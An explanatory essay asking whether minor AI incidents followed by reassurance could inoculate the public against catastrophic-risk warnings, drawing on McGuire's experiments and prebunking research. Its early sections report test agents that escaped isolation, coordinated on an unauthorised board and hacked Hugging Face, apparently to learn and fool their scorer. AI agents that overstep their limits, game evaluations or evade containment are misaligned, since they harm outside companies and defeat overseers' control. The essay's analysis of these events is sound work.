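# Inoculation theory and small AI incidents: could minor scares make the public resist warnings of catastrophe?

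## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Inoculation theory comes from social psychology and concerns how people come to resist persuasion. The American psychologist William McGuire set it out around 1961. He proposed that a person who meets a weak attack on a belief, together with an answer to it, will better resist a strong attack later.

The theory might apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose small accidents with AI systems keep reaching the news, people stop each one before it does much damage, and somebody then explains why nobody need worry. After enough of these accidents, the public may be harder to alarm and may stay calm when a serious warning arrives. This application goes well beyond the cases McGuire studied.

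### The vaccine analogy

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, started from the idea that people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding arguments against them, and seldom build up reasons in favour. This leaves them like a child raised in a germ-free house, who is healthy but has no defences against a first real infection. McGuire expected that mentioning the arguments against a belief and refuting them in detail would help people resist later attacks on it, much as a weakened virus stimulates the body's defences. He worked with what he called cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone in a society accepts without question, because people have had the least practice defending them.

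One of his truisms was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. In this example, that is the *protected belief*, the belief that an inoculation is meant to preserve. An *attack* is a message that argues against it, such as an article claiming that modern research has shown yearly visits to be a mistake. A *weakened attack* makes a similar case in a form that is easy to resist, because it is brief, poorly argued, or immediately answered. For example, someone might mention the objection that yearly visits would swamp the medical system, then explain why they would not. That explanation is the *refutation*. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* gives the rule of thumb that the attack should be too weak to change the person's position but strong enough to trigger protective responses such as critical thinking.

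*The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (Compton and van der Linden, 2026) defines *threat* as the recognition that a position is vulnerable to influence, not as danger to life or property. A person feels threat when they notice that someone could successfully challenge a belief that had seemed safe, which motivates them to prepare a defence. An explicit warning that an attack is coming can produce threat. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023), a replication of McGuire's first experiment, points out that unexpected counterarguments can produce it too. More threat does not reliably increase resistance, and Compton and van der Linden suggest that there may be a threshold of threat a person must reach before they start defending their position.

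Much current work on inoculation is called *prebunking*, which means preparing people for misinformation before they meet it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025), describes the usual method, which is to warn people that someone may try to mislead them with a certain claim and then explain why the claim is false. Prebunkers assume that the attack is false, but the mechanism doesn't require it to be. McGuire told his student subjects afterwards that he had prepared his messages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence. If a refutation can help people resist a false claim, it can in principle help them resist a true one, which is why the theory is worth applying to warnings about AI.

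### The catastrophic-risk argument

In the AI case the strong attack is the *catastrophic-risk argument*, which holds that future AI systems could escape human control and cause mass death or the permanent loss of human power. Its proponents argue roughly as follows. Companies are building systems that can plan, write software and act for long stretches without supervision, and competition pushes each company to build the next one quickly. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system exactly the aims its makers intend. A system with somewhat wrong aims, whatever they are, will often achieve them better if it has more access, more resources and less interruption. People can still notice and undo most of what today's systems get wrong, but they may not be able to do so with systems that outmatch their overseers or work together in great numbers. Proponents think disaster is not certain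 but is likely enough to justify precautions in advance, since nobody could take them afterwards. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on giving systems the intended aims, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, AI systems that pursue a task by themselves over many steps, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls and, without any human directing them to, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company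 that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 700 of them went on to join the attack. Many of these agents had an impossible task. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

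The harm was modest. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the agents were active in its systems for about two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets that seemed related to the tests, but did not affect other customers' models or data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. Hugging Face's security team needed two weeks to clean up, however, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, which summarises the complaint that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November.

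Judged by its harm, this was a *small incident*, an event in which an AI system acts outside its permitted bounds, people stop it, and it does limited damage. It only loosely meets the condition that people stop the system. Hugging Face said that it had caught and contained the attack, but Wijk and colleagues say activity dropped partly because many of the agents' runs had simply ended. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, days after the main attack on Hugging Face. "Small" describes only the damage, regardless of how much the event revealed about what such systems can do.

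The Nation reports that Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies and Meta's agents had hacked one. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described unauthorised actions during security tests by agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Other OpenAI cases included activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some of these cases only after outsiders had made them public. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but no court has yet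 examined that allegation. Whatever the right count, the year's reports fit the claim's description of a run of incidents.

### The example and the theory side by side

| Part of the theory | McGuire's yearly check-up | The AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Protected belief | Everyone should see a doctor once a year | AI will stay under human control |
| Weakened attack | A short mention of the objection that visits would swamp the medical system | News that agents escaped a test and broke into another company |
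| Threat | The reader notices that the belief is open to challenge | The reader notices that control over AI could fail |
| Refutation | A detailed answer to the objection | Reassurance that the damage was slight and the cause ordinary |
| Attack | A full-length case against yearly visits | The catastrophic-risk argument |

The weakened attack is the part of the comparison that fits least well. McGuire used a written argument with the refutation directly below it. An AI incident is an event that nobody staged to persuade anyone, and most people know of it only through news stories such as Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). The incident counts as an attack on the protected belief only if readers take it as a reason to doubt that people can keep AI under control.

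*Reassurance* means a public message saying that an incident was contained, had an ordinary cause, or does not point to greater danger. It need not come from the company at fault. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) quotes one of his staff as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Reassurance can also come from the industry's critics. The Nation complains that a surprising number of the harshest ones dismissed the reports as marketing meant to show how powerful AI companies' products are. A reader who accepts that explanation also has a reason not to worry about the incident.

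### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the claim becomes an argument:

1. A small incident works as a weakened attack on the belief that AI will stay under human control.
2. Reassurance works as a refutation, and people accept it.
3. The resistance that results carries over to later and larger warnings, including the catastrophic-risk argument.
4. Enough people hold the protected belief for the effect to matter.

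An incident can work as a weakened attack only if the news disturbs people enough that they feel a threat to their belief, but not so much that they immediately give it up. Some people will barely notice the story and others will see it as enough proof to abandon the belief, so it won't inoculate either group.

Reassurance has to reach the people who heard the bad news. They must also trust whoever gives it, and keep trusting them as more facts come out. The last condition is hard to meet in the Hugging Face case, because the number of agents involved became public only in late August, five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, and researchers later told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May.

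Carry-over is a stronger assumption than it may seem. Learning why one break-in did little damage reassures a person about that break-in, but the catastrophic-risk argument concerns future systems and harm on a different scale. A person can accept the reassurance completely and still find that argument convincing. McGuire found that protection was weaker against attacks that used new arguments than against attacks that repeated the refuted ones.

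McGuire chose beliefs that almost nobody doubted. Belief in human control of AI may not be that widely held, since a Pew poll cited by The Nation found that 52 per cent of adults are more concerned than excited about AI. But people can be concerned about AI and still think that humans will stay in charge, so the poll does not settle the question. Inoculation also does not require a universal belief. Compton and van der Linden describe newer work on "therapeutic" inoculation, which researchers give to people who do not yet hold the belief in question.

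If all four premises hold, each small incident that ends with the public accepting reassurance leaves people less open to the catastrophic-risk argument than they would otherwise have been. A government that waited for public alarm before acting might then wait too long. The public would become more resistant whether or not the argument is sound. That resistance would spare people a false alarm if the argument is unsound, but would make a catastrophe harder to prevent if it is sound.

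The claim requires all four premises to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about 24 per cent. Even if one of them is false, people might still become harder to alarm because they tire of the stories. Psychologists call this *habituation*, and it needs no counter-argument, reassurance or protected belief. A public that had stopped caring about AI incidents would therefore not be enough to show that inoculation had taken place.

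### The rival prediction

Many of those closest to the July incident expect the opposite effect. A *warning shot* is a limited AI failure that persuades people of a greater danger to come. OpenAI used the phrase in its account of the incident, as did Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that this was a major warning shot and might be the last. Anyone who doubted that hundreds of agents could slip their controls and cooperate against an outside company has now seen it happen, and has reason to expect more of the next generation of systems, even if the damage this time was slight. The Nation compares the disclosures to cockroaches in a kitchen, where one suggests an infestation and each new sighting ought to cause more worry.

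These writers are saying what the incident ought to teach people. Some of them study AI risk professionally, so their reaction is poor evidence of how the public will respond. The same news could also alarm readers who distrust AI companies and reassure those who trust them, so that each prediction would be right about part of the public.

The two accounts make conflicting predictions about someone who has read about a small incident, accepted the reassurance, and then hears the full argument for catastrophic risk. If the incident inoculated her, the argument will persuade her less than it persuades a similar person who never heard of the incident. If the incident was a warning shot, the argument will persuade her more, or the incident will already have mostly persuaded her.

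## McGuire's experiments on weakened attacks

The idea that a small scare could protect people against a larger one rests on a handful of experiments that McGuire and his colleagues ran on American students in the early 1960s. *Inoculation Theory and Affect* (Compton, Ivanov and Hester, 2022) attributes his work partly to concern for people who cannot walk away from persuasion, such as prisoners of war. He was also following up earlier research. During the Second World War the US Army had asked psychologists how to stop soldiers from believing that the war would soon be over. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a thesis that reviews this work in detail, recounts that the psychologists compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones. In 1953 Lumsdaine and Janis found that people who had heard both sides better resisted later propaganda. But a two-sided message gives reasons for a belief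 and also deals with reasons against it, and McGuire wanted to know which of these made people resistant.

To find out, he needed beliefs that his students had never had to defend, and he found them in health. About three quarters of the students he tested marked the top of a 15-point scale for statements such as "mental illness is not contagious". The other statements were that people should brush their teeth after every meal, that penicillin had almost always benefited mankind, and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early. Cultural truisms like these also suited his purpose because agreement with them starts near the top of the scale, which leaves plenty of room for an attack to lower it and for a defence to limit the drop.

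### The first experiment

McGuire and Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. Their participants were introductory psychology students, who had to take part in at least one experiment. As a cover story, the experimenters told them they were taking a test of analytical thinking.

In the first session, each student worked through *defences* of several of the truisms, McGuire's word for material meant to protect a belief. A *supportive* defence gave reasons in favour of the truism and mentioned no objections. A *refutational* defence raised objections and answered them. The essays McGuire used in a companion study the same year were each about 600 words long. The supportive essay on yearly visits to the doctor explained that check-ups catch illness early and limit epidemics. The refutational essay began with a remark that the belief was obviously true but that people sometimes heard misguided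 attacks on it. It then answered two of those attacks in detail.

In the first experiment, some students read their defences, with or without underlining the key clauses. Others had to write the arguments themselves, with or without an outline. Two days later they read an attack that used the same objections the refutational defence had answered, then rated how far they believed the truism. A rating of 13 to 15 meant "definitely true", 10 to 12 "probably true", 7 to 9 "uncertain", and anything lower probably or definitely false. For comparison, the experimenters also collected ratings from students who had met only a defence, only an attack, or neither.

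Averaged over reading and writing, the means that Vinson gives come out as follows:

| Defence | Mean belief without an attack | Mean belief after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.62 | 6.64 |
| Supportive | 14.3 | 7.39 |
| Refutational | 13.9 | about 10.3 |

A single essay attacking the truism moved undefended students from the edge of "definitely true" to the edge of "probably false". The supportive defence barely helped: students who received it averaged 7.39, not reliably higher than the undefended students' 6.64. Students who had already seen the objections along with their refutations lost some confidence but still thought the truism probably true. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between them and the undefended students less than once in a thousand times.

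Before the attack, the supportive defence had looked like the better one because it raised belief the most. That belief then collapsed under attack, which McGuire called the "paper tiger" effect. The contrast was sharper in the companion study, where students who had read only a refutation, and no attack, rated the truism at 11.30, below the 12.44 of students who had read nothing, although that difference was not reliable. McGuire concluded that a message's immediate effect on belief is a poor guide to how much protection it gives. Opinion polls may therefore be a poor way to detect inoculation, because a public that feels a little less sure after an AI incident could still have become harder to persuade.

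McGuire explained the paper tiger by arguing that people see no point in reasons for something they have never doubted, so they skim the supportive essay and remember little of it. But a refuted objection comes as a small shock, and someone who has just learned that others dispute the value of tooth-brushing has a reason to want arguments for it.

However, the students with the refutational defence had already seen answers to the exact objections in the attack, so they may simply have remembered them. To rule this out, McGuire had to attack the truisms with objections that he had not refuted.

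### New arguments and the passage of time

The companion study did this with 168 students at the University of Illinois, who read everything in one two-hour session. The attack alone brought belief down from 12.44 to 9.94. Students who had read the refutation beforehand ended at 12.16 when the attack repeated the refuted objections, close to complete protection. When the attack used new objections, they ended at 9.96, about the same as students who had read no refutation.

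That result seems to favour the duller explanation, but another experiment, described by Vinson, had come out differently. In that study, a week passed between the defence and the attack. The attack lowered undefended students' belief scores from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had read refutations of objections the attack did not use ended at 8.70, not reliably different from students who had read refutations of those it did use. Both defended groups also found the attack less credible than undefended students did. Undefended students rated its arguments 53.69 out of 70 for credibility, while those who had seen the same objections refuted rated them 45.20. Reading refutations of some objections had apparently lowered students' opinion of objections to the truism in general.

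McGuire reconciled the two results by considering how protection changes over time. A refutation supplies answers immediately, but only to the objections it covers. The motive to find further arguments takes longer to have an effect, because people are unpractised at defending truisms and have to gather arguments from scratch. So protection against the same objections should be strongest at first and then fade as people forget the answers. Protection against new objections should start low, rise for a while, and then fade.

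He tested this in 1962 with attacks immediately, two days or seven days after the defence. When the attack repeated the refuted objections, belief was still 11.08 after two days but had dropped reliably by the seventh. When the objections were new, students resisted better after two days than immediately, as he had predicted. Supportive defences gave little protection, which had vanished within the week. A 1964 experiment with no delay loosely fitted the pattern. Refuting the same objections removed about 60 per cent of the attack's effect and refuting different ones removed about 30 per cent, but the attack was so weak that neither defence was reliably better than none.

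The companion study also suggests a quicker way of protecting people against new objections. After an attack that used new objections, students who had read both a supportive essay and a refutation ended at 11.25, compared with 9.96 for those who had read only the refutation. The supportive essay became useful once students had a reason to read it properly. This is good evidence for McGuire's account, since remembering answers to old objections could not have helped against new ones.

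In the same study, some students read the refutation *after* the attack, and it worked just as well, leaving them at 12.31. Within a single session, then, giving the refutation first had no added benefit. McGuire thought longer gaps might change this, but his study could not show it. If a good answer works equally well afterwards, the case for giving it in advance is mainly practical, because the person with the answer may not be around when the attack comes.

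Whether students read the defence or wrote it also mattered. In the first experiment, those who read refutations scored between 11.1 and 11.5 after the attack, while those who had to write their own scored between 9.2 and 9.5. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, notes that about half of those writing without an outline produced one argument or none. Yet in a later experiment, where the attack used objections that the defence had not covered, writing did better than reading. McGuire reasoned that a reader who is given the answer can stop there, while a student given only an objection has to look for an answer. Most people who hear about an AI incident are in the reader's position, because they see the official explanation with the news or soon after it and have little need to work one out.

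### Threat and counter-arguing

In McGuire's account, a refutational defence creates threat and gives people material and practice for *counter-arguing*, which means raising objections to one's own view and answering them. A supportive defence creates no threat, so it should gain the most when a threat comes from another source.

McGuire and Papageorgis tested this in 1962 by warning some students that an attack was coming. Warned students ended at 11.67 and unwarned ones at 10.93, and all of the gain came from students given supportive defences. The warning added nothing to refutational defences, presumably because their readers already felt threatened. In his 1964 work, McGuire also found that defences designed to be more threatening produced more resistance. These results are the best evidence in the series that threat matters.

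The early evidence on counter-arguing is much thinner. When McGuire asked students to write down arguments against the attack, those who had read refutations produced slightly more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Judges rated the quality of this group's arguments at 3.19 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for students given no defense. Vinson doubts that this gap means anything, because the judges were high-school teachers with no training in assessing arguments.

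Compton and colleagues report that decades of research have found both threat and counter-arguing in people who go through inoculation. But they also describe a series of studies that used statistical models to trace how inoculation produces resistance, and part of the effect seemed to involve neither. In one of these studies, published by Pfau and colleagues in 2001, messages written to make people happy produced the most resistance, even though messages written to make them angry created more threat. Pfau's team said they had no obvious theoretical explanation, but one of their guesses was that the happy message was more reassuring.

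Threat can also reduce persuasion without any refutation. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, cite an earlier review of 12 studies in which people warned before a message were less persuaded by it than people who were not. They also discuss whether some warnings might make people easier to persuade. Overall, the evidence suggests that threat helps when people are complacent, but nobody has shown that inoculation always needs it. So if a survey found that an AI incident left most people unworried, that would be evidence against inoculation but would not rule it out.

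McGuire's group also tested reassurance, meaning an outside boost to students' confidence in the truism. Reassurance after an AI incident goes further, since it usually includes some answer to the worry. Anderson and McGuire found in 1965 that reassurance given before a supportive defence made the defence less effective, apparently because students became overconfident. It did not weaken refutational defences. In McGuire's 1964 experiment with refutational defences, more reassurance led to more resistance. He suggested that the order mattered, because reassurance that comes first puts people off their guard, while reassurance after a threat strengthens people who are already building a defence.

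An AI incident followed by a calming statement has the order that McGuire thought favourable, but the evidence for his suggestion is weak. He compared the two orders directly in the companion study, putting supportive arguments either before or after the refutation, and the results were almost identical. He attributed this to the lack of any gap between the messages, which is plausible but leaves the idea untested.

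### The 2023 replication

McGuire reported his statistics so sparsely that a large meta-analysis in 2010 had to leave out all of his experiments. This made it hard to tell how big his effects were, or whether they would recur under stricter conditions. Fransen and colleagues preregistered their plan and repeated the first experiment with students at three Dutch universities.

The researchers changed McGuire's design, in which students met different kinds of defence on different truisms, so one treatment could have influenced another. They gave each Dutch student the same treatment on both of two topics: refutational essays, supportive essays or nothing. One topic was the penicillin truism, lightly updated to refer to antibiotics, for which they used McGuire's original texts. The other was the importance of investing in education. Students rated both beliefs straight after the first session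 and again after reading the attacks two to seven days later.

Of the 1,331 students who started, 679 remained in the analysis. The researchers removed 207 for taking part more than once and another 188 because they doubted at least one of the supposed truisms from the start. Others dropped out between sessions. The final sample was smaller than the researchers had planned, but large enough to detect an effect of the size they found.

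Belief fell by 2.22 points among students who had read nothing, 2.40 among those who had read supportive essays, and 1.40 among those who had read refutations. The advantage of refutations over no essay was 0.21 on a standard measure, *f*, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.25 as medium. This is almost exactly the average in the 2010 meta-analysis.

The smaller fall slightly overstates the benefit, because the students who had read refutations started lower. Right after the first session, they scored 12.91 and those who had read nothing scored 13.13. After the attack, the scores were 11.51 and 10.91. The refutation therefore left students 0.6 points higher on a 15-point scale, compared with about 3.7 points in 1961. The Dutch attacks did much less damage than McGuire's, so there was less for a defence to prevent.

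The result also depended on the topic. On education, belief fell by 3.04 points without an essay and by 1.74 with a refutation. On antibiotics, the falls were 1.40 and 1.06, too close to tell apart. The antibiotics test was closest to the original, so the lack of a clear difference there is a real weakness in the evidence. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the sixty-year-old texts may no longer have been credible.

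The replication, a larger and more careful study than McGuire's, supported his central finding that refuted objections protect beliefs better than favourable reasons do, and it did so on both topics. But it did not compare old with new objections, or set out to measure how protection changes with delay. McGuire's claims on these two questions, which an application to AI would depend on most, still rest on his own experiments.

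### Does control over AI resemble a truism?

The original theory requires a belief that people have not practised defending, an attack they can defeat, and time to build a defence before the strong attack arrives. People usually have plenty of time between an AI incident and their first serious encounter with the catastrophic-risk argument. They may even have too much, because protection was already fading after a week in some of McGuire's conditions. The attack is harder to get right, because nobody can adjust the strength of an accident as McGuire could adjust the strength of an essay.

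"AI will stay under human control" looks something like a truism. People are used to machines that do what they are for and stop when somebody switches them off. Few have ever needed to explain why this will continue, and many would probably do no better than the students who struggled to write a defense of chest X-rays. But filmmakers and novelists have attacked the belief for decades, and some of the people who build AI now attack it in public, whereas tooth-brushing never had such opponents.

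A truism may easily become an ordinary opinion. When Vinson tested the tooth-brushing belief in 1978, students gave it the top score on only a quarter of the scales they filled in. In the pilot study for the Dutch replication, none of McGuire's original truisms reached an average of 13. Foster, who already had doubts in the 1960s, gave Canadian psychology students five minutes to write arguments against various statements. They wrote between two and three for each truism, about as many as for more disputed statements. They should have struggled if they had been as sheltered from opposing arguments as McGuire supposed.

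McGuire warned against extending his results to controversial beliefs. He thought that people who know others disagree with them already have a motive to collect supporting reasons, and might avoid refutations that remind them of the other side's best points. He also cautioned that he had tested only one kind of attack, an authoritative-sounding essay that students had to read. People may instead come across the catastrophic-risk argument on a web page they can close, or hear it from a friend.

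Other researchers found that inoculation could also protect beliefs that were not truisms. Szybillo and Heslin (1973) used a controversial issue in marketing and found that every defence they tried gave some resistance, with refutation giving more than support. In 1978 Pryor and Steinfatt, whose work Vinson describes, argued that people can benefit from inoculation even if they have heard a belief criticised before, so long as the particular attack is new to them, just as a measles vaccine can help someone who has had chickenpox. In their experiment, refuting the same objections that the later attack used protected even beliefs about which students were roughly neutral.

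This helps the AI case considerably, because a person can be familiar with the subject without having met the attack. She may have seen a dozen films about rebellious robots and never have heard the argument that a system with slightly wrong aims would have reason to resist interruption.

Pryor and Steinfatt also found that supportive defences protected students' firmly held beliefs just as well as refutational ones. They had expected to reproduce McGuire's paper tiger effect for these beliefs but could not. Pryor suggested that the beliefs were no longer truisms, and that people who knew the subject was open to argument found plain supporting reasons worth remembering. If belief in control over AI is no longer a truism either, years of products that work as intended could make the public as hard to alarm as any number of small incidents would, and the incidents would have no special role.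 Szybillo and Heslin's finding suggests otherwise, so the question is unsettled.

Polls can measure how many people expect AI to stay under control. To find out whether that belief is a truism in McGuire's sense, a pollster would also have to ask those people for their reasons and see how many could give any.

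## How large the effect is in modern prebunking studies

The benefit in McGuire's first experiment was about six times as large as in the Dutch replication, so the two studies are a poor guide to the effect of a typical inoculation. The communication researchers John Banas and Stephen Rains averaged the results of 54 tests in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). By then, researchers had moved beyond truisms and were trying to protect opinions that people openly argue about, such as support for a political candidate.

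After an attack, inoculated people held on to their beliefs better than people who had received no message, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.) If one person were picked at random from each group, the inoculated person would hold the belief more firmly in about 62 out of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if inoculation did nothing. The advantage over people who had read a supportive message was only 0.22 standard deviations, or about 56 pairs in 100. Inoculation helps on average, but many inoculated people still end up less sure of the belief than people who had no protection.

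Banas and Rains did not find support for some of McGuire's more specific predictions. People who felt more threat did not resist persuasion significantly better, and neither did people who cared more about the topic. McGuire had also expected protection to build up for a while before fading, but it did not. The result on threat matters most for AI, because it gives no reason to think that a very alarming incident would make people more resistant to later warnings than a mildly worrying one would.

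### Teaching techniques instead of answers

A refutation mainly covers the claim it answers, and people who spread misinformation can always make up another. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that fact-checks also tend to arrive after a claim has spread. Many psychologists have therefore switched from preparing people for particular claims to teaching them to recognise the techniques that misleading messages share. A person might learn that misinformation often relies on fake experts, and see a few harmless examples. The examples serve as the weakened attack, and an explanation of how they mislead serves as the refutation.

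*Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) describes five short videos of this kind, which the researchers made and tested in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and then in a field study on YouTube. Each video dealt with one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent argument, false choices between two options, scapegoating, or attacks on a person instead of on what they said.

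The best-known example is a free browser game called Bad News, which people have played more than a million times. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe it in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. For about 15 minutes, players pose as fake news producers and try to gain followers without losing all credibility. They earn a badge for each technique they use: impersonating people, stirring up emotion, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The designers hope that people who have used these techniques in the game will notice when others use them in real life.

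In 2019 Roozenbeek and van der Linden published a large test of the game. In a voluntary in-game survey, players rated the reliability of five news items from 1 to 7, before and after playing. The researchers had written three false items, each to show one technique from the game, and the other two items reported real events. More than 14,000 players rated each item both times. Their ratings of the false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true items fell by 0.04 or less.

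The survey had obvious limits. The players had chosen both to play the game and to take the survey, they rated only five items, the same ones both times, and no comparison group rated the items without playing. Later studies added comparison groups, some of which played Tetris, and most of these studies again found that belief in false items fell. In some of the studies, belief in true items also fell, but by less.

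### Better judgement or more distrust

People may reject more false stories because they have become better at telling them from true ones, an ability psychologists call *discernment*, or because they have become more suspicious of everything they read. A study that counts only the false stories they reject cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Signal detection theory separates discernment from *response bias*. It assumes that every news item seems true to a person to some degree. True items seem truer on average than false ones, but the two overlap, so no cut-off sorts them perfectly. The person calls an item true if it seems truer than her own cut-off, called the *criterion*. Discernment is the distance between the average true item and the average false one, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d prime"). Response bias is a general lean towards answering "true" or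 "false", measured by the position of the criterion.

Both numbers can be worked out from two percentages, the share of true items a person accepts (H) and the share of false items she accepts (F):

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 70 per cent becomes 0.52 and 40 per cent becomes −0.25. Someone who accepts 70 per cent of true items and 40 per cent of false ones therefore has a d′ of 0.52 + 0.25, which comes to 0.78 before rounding. Her criterion is about −0.14, and the minus sign means that she leans towards answering "true". Suppose she then goes through some training, with one of two results:

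| | True items accepted | False items accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After, if she distrusts everything more | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| After, if she distrusts only false items more | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

In both cases she accepts ten percentage points fewer false items, and both would look like successes in a study that reported nothing else. But in the first case she has not become any better at telling true from false, because her acceptance of true items has fallen by just as much.

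Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suspected that prebunking games did mostly this. They went back to the data from five published papers on Bad News and on Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, and measured discernment and bias separately. Because participants had used seven-point scales, the two researchers could calculate discernment as the chance that a person rates a random true item as more trustworthy than a random false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their bias index runs from −1 to +1, with positive numbers for a lean towards "false". These are some of their results:

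| Group | People | Discernment, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News survey, published 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, +0.04 |
| Bad News players, published 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | +0.07, +0.24 |
| Bad News players, published 2021 | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, +0.14 |
| Go Viral! players, published 2021 | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | +0.05, +0.21 |
| Comparison group for Go Viral! | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | +0.08, +0.11 |

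In all four groups of players, bias towards answering "false" increased by more than discernment improved. The Bad News players of 2020 and 2021 improved in discernment by no more than chance could easily produce. Go Viral! players improved, but so did people who had not played the game, which suggests that some of the gain came from practice with the test. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games made people warier of all news without making them better judges of it.

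Their own numbers support that conclusion better in some cases than in others. In the 2019 survey, discernment rose only slightly, but with more than 13,000 players the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Players accepted true items at about the same rate as before and accepted fewer false ones. The last row of the worked example shows the same pattern, with the criterion moving from −0.14 to 0 even though the person trusts true news as much as before. A shift in bias therefore doesn't prove that people have started to doubt true news, and a reader also needs to check whether acceptance of true items changed.

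Other teams have since collected new data. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found that playing the game made people more likely to call posts false but had little if any effect on discernment. The researchers could not tell whether the posts seemed less true to players or whether players were only using the rating scale differently. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues that also found more scepticism and no better discernment.

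An earlier study in India found that the Bad News game improved discernment, but it gave participants one set of headlines before they played and another set afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study, varied which set came first. Across all participants, neither discernment nor bias changed significantly. Only those who saw the headlines in the original order became more inclined to answer "false", and even that evidence was indecisive. The simplest explanation is that the second set of headlines looked less believable to begin with, so some of the effect that earlier studies credited to the game may have come from their choice of headlines.

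Supporters of prebunking replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people generally more sceptical or more gullible. If they are right, the earlier reanalysis drew too strong a conclusion from too few studies.

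Stafford finds the reply rigorous but has one reservation, which is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the 2019 Bad News study, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. If the group's false items tend to show the taught techniques more plainly than real misinformation does, participants could learn to spot those items without getting much better at judging the news they see. Stafford does not claim that the items have this flaw, only that combining experiments from one group cannot rule it out, since all of them could share it.

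The size of the benefit is less disputed than its nature. A separate meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, put the average gain in telling credible from misleading content at 0.20 standard deviations, or about 56 pairs in 100 on the comparison used earlier. Results on people's intention to share misinformation varied too widely between studies to show a reliable fall. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports somewhat larger effects on misleading posts, 0.33 and 0.29, for the two versions of Bad Vaxx, a more recent game about vaccines. In the first two of the paper's three experiments, the game had no significant effect on how people rated posts that were not misleading.

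Good prebunking probably improves discernment slightly, at least for material that resembles the training, and some versions probably also make people warier in general. Independent groups have mostly found less favourable results than the developers of prebunking games have, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

### Where inoculation did little

Recognising a manipulation technique is useful only if it helps people decide what to believe. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) summarises five studies with 7,286 participants. People who had learned about emotional manipulation were better at identifying it, but they became better at telling true from false only if they also received an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether what they are reading is true. One likely reason is that accurate news can be emotional too, so a reader who notices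 the emotion still has to judge whether the news is true.

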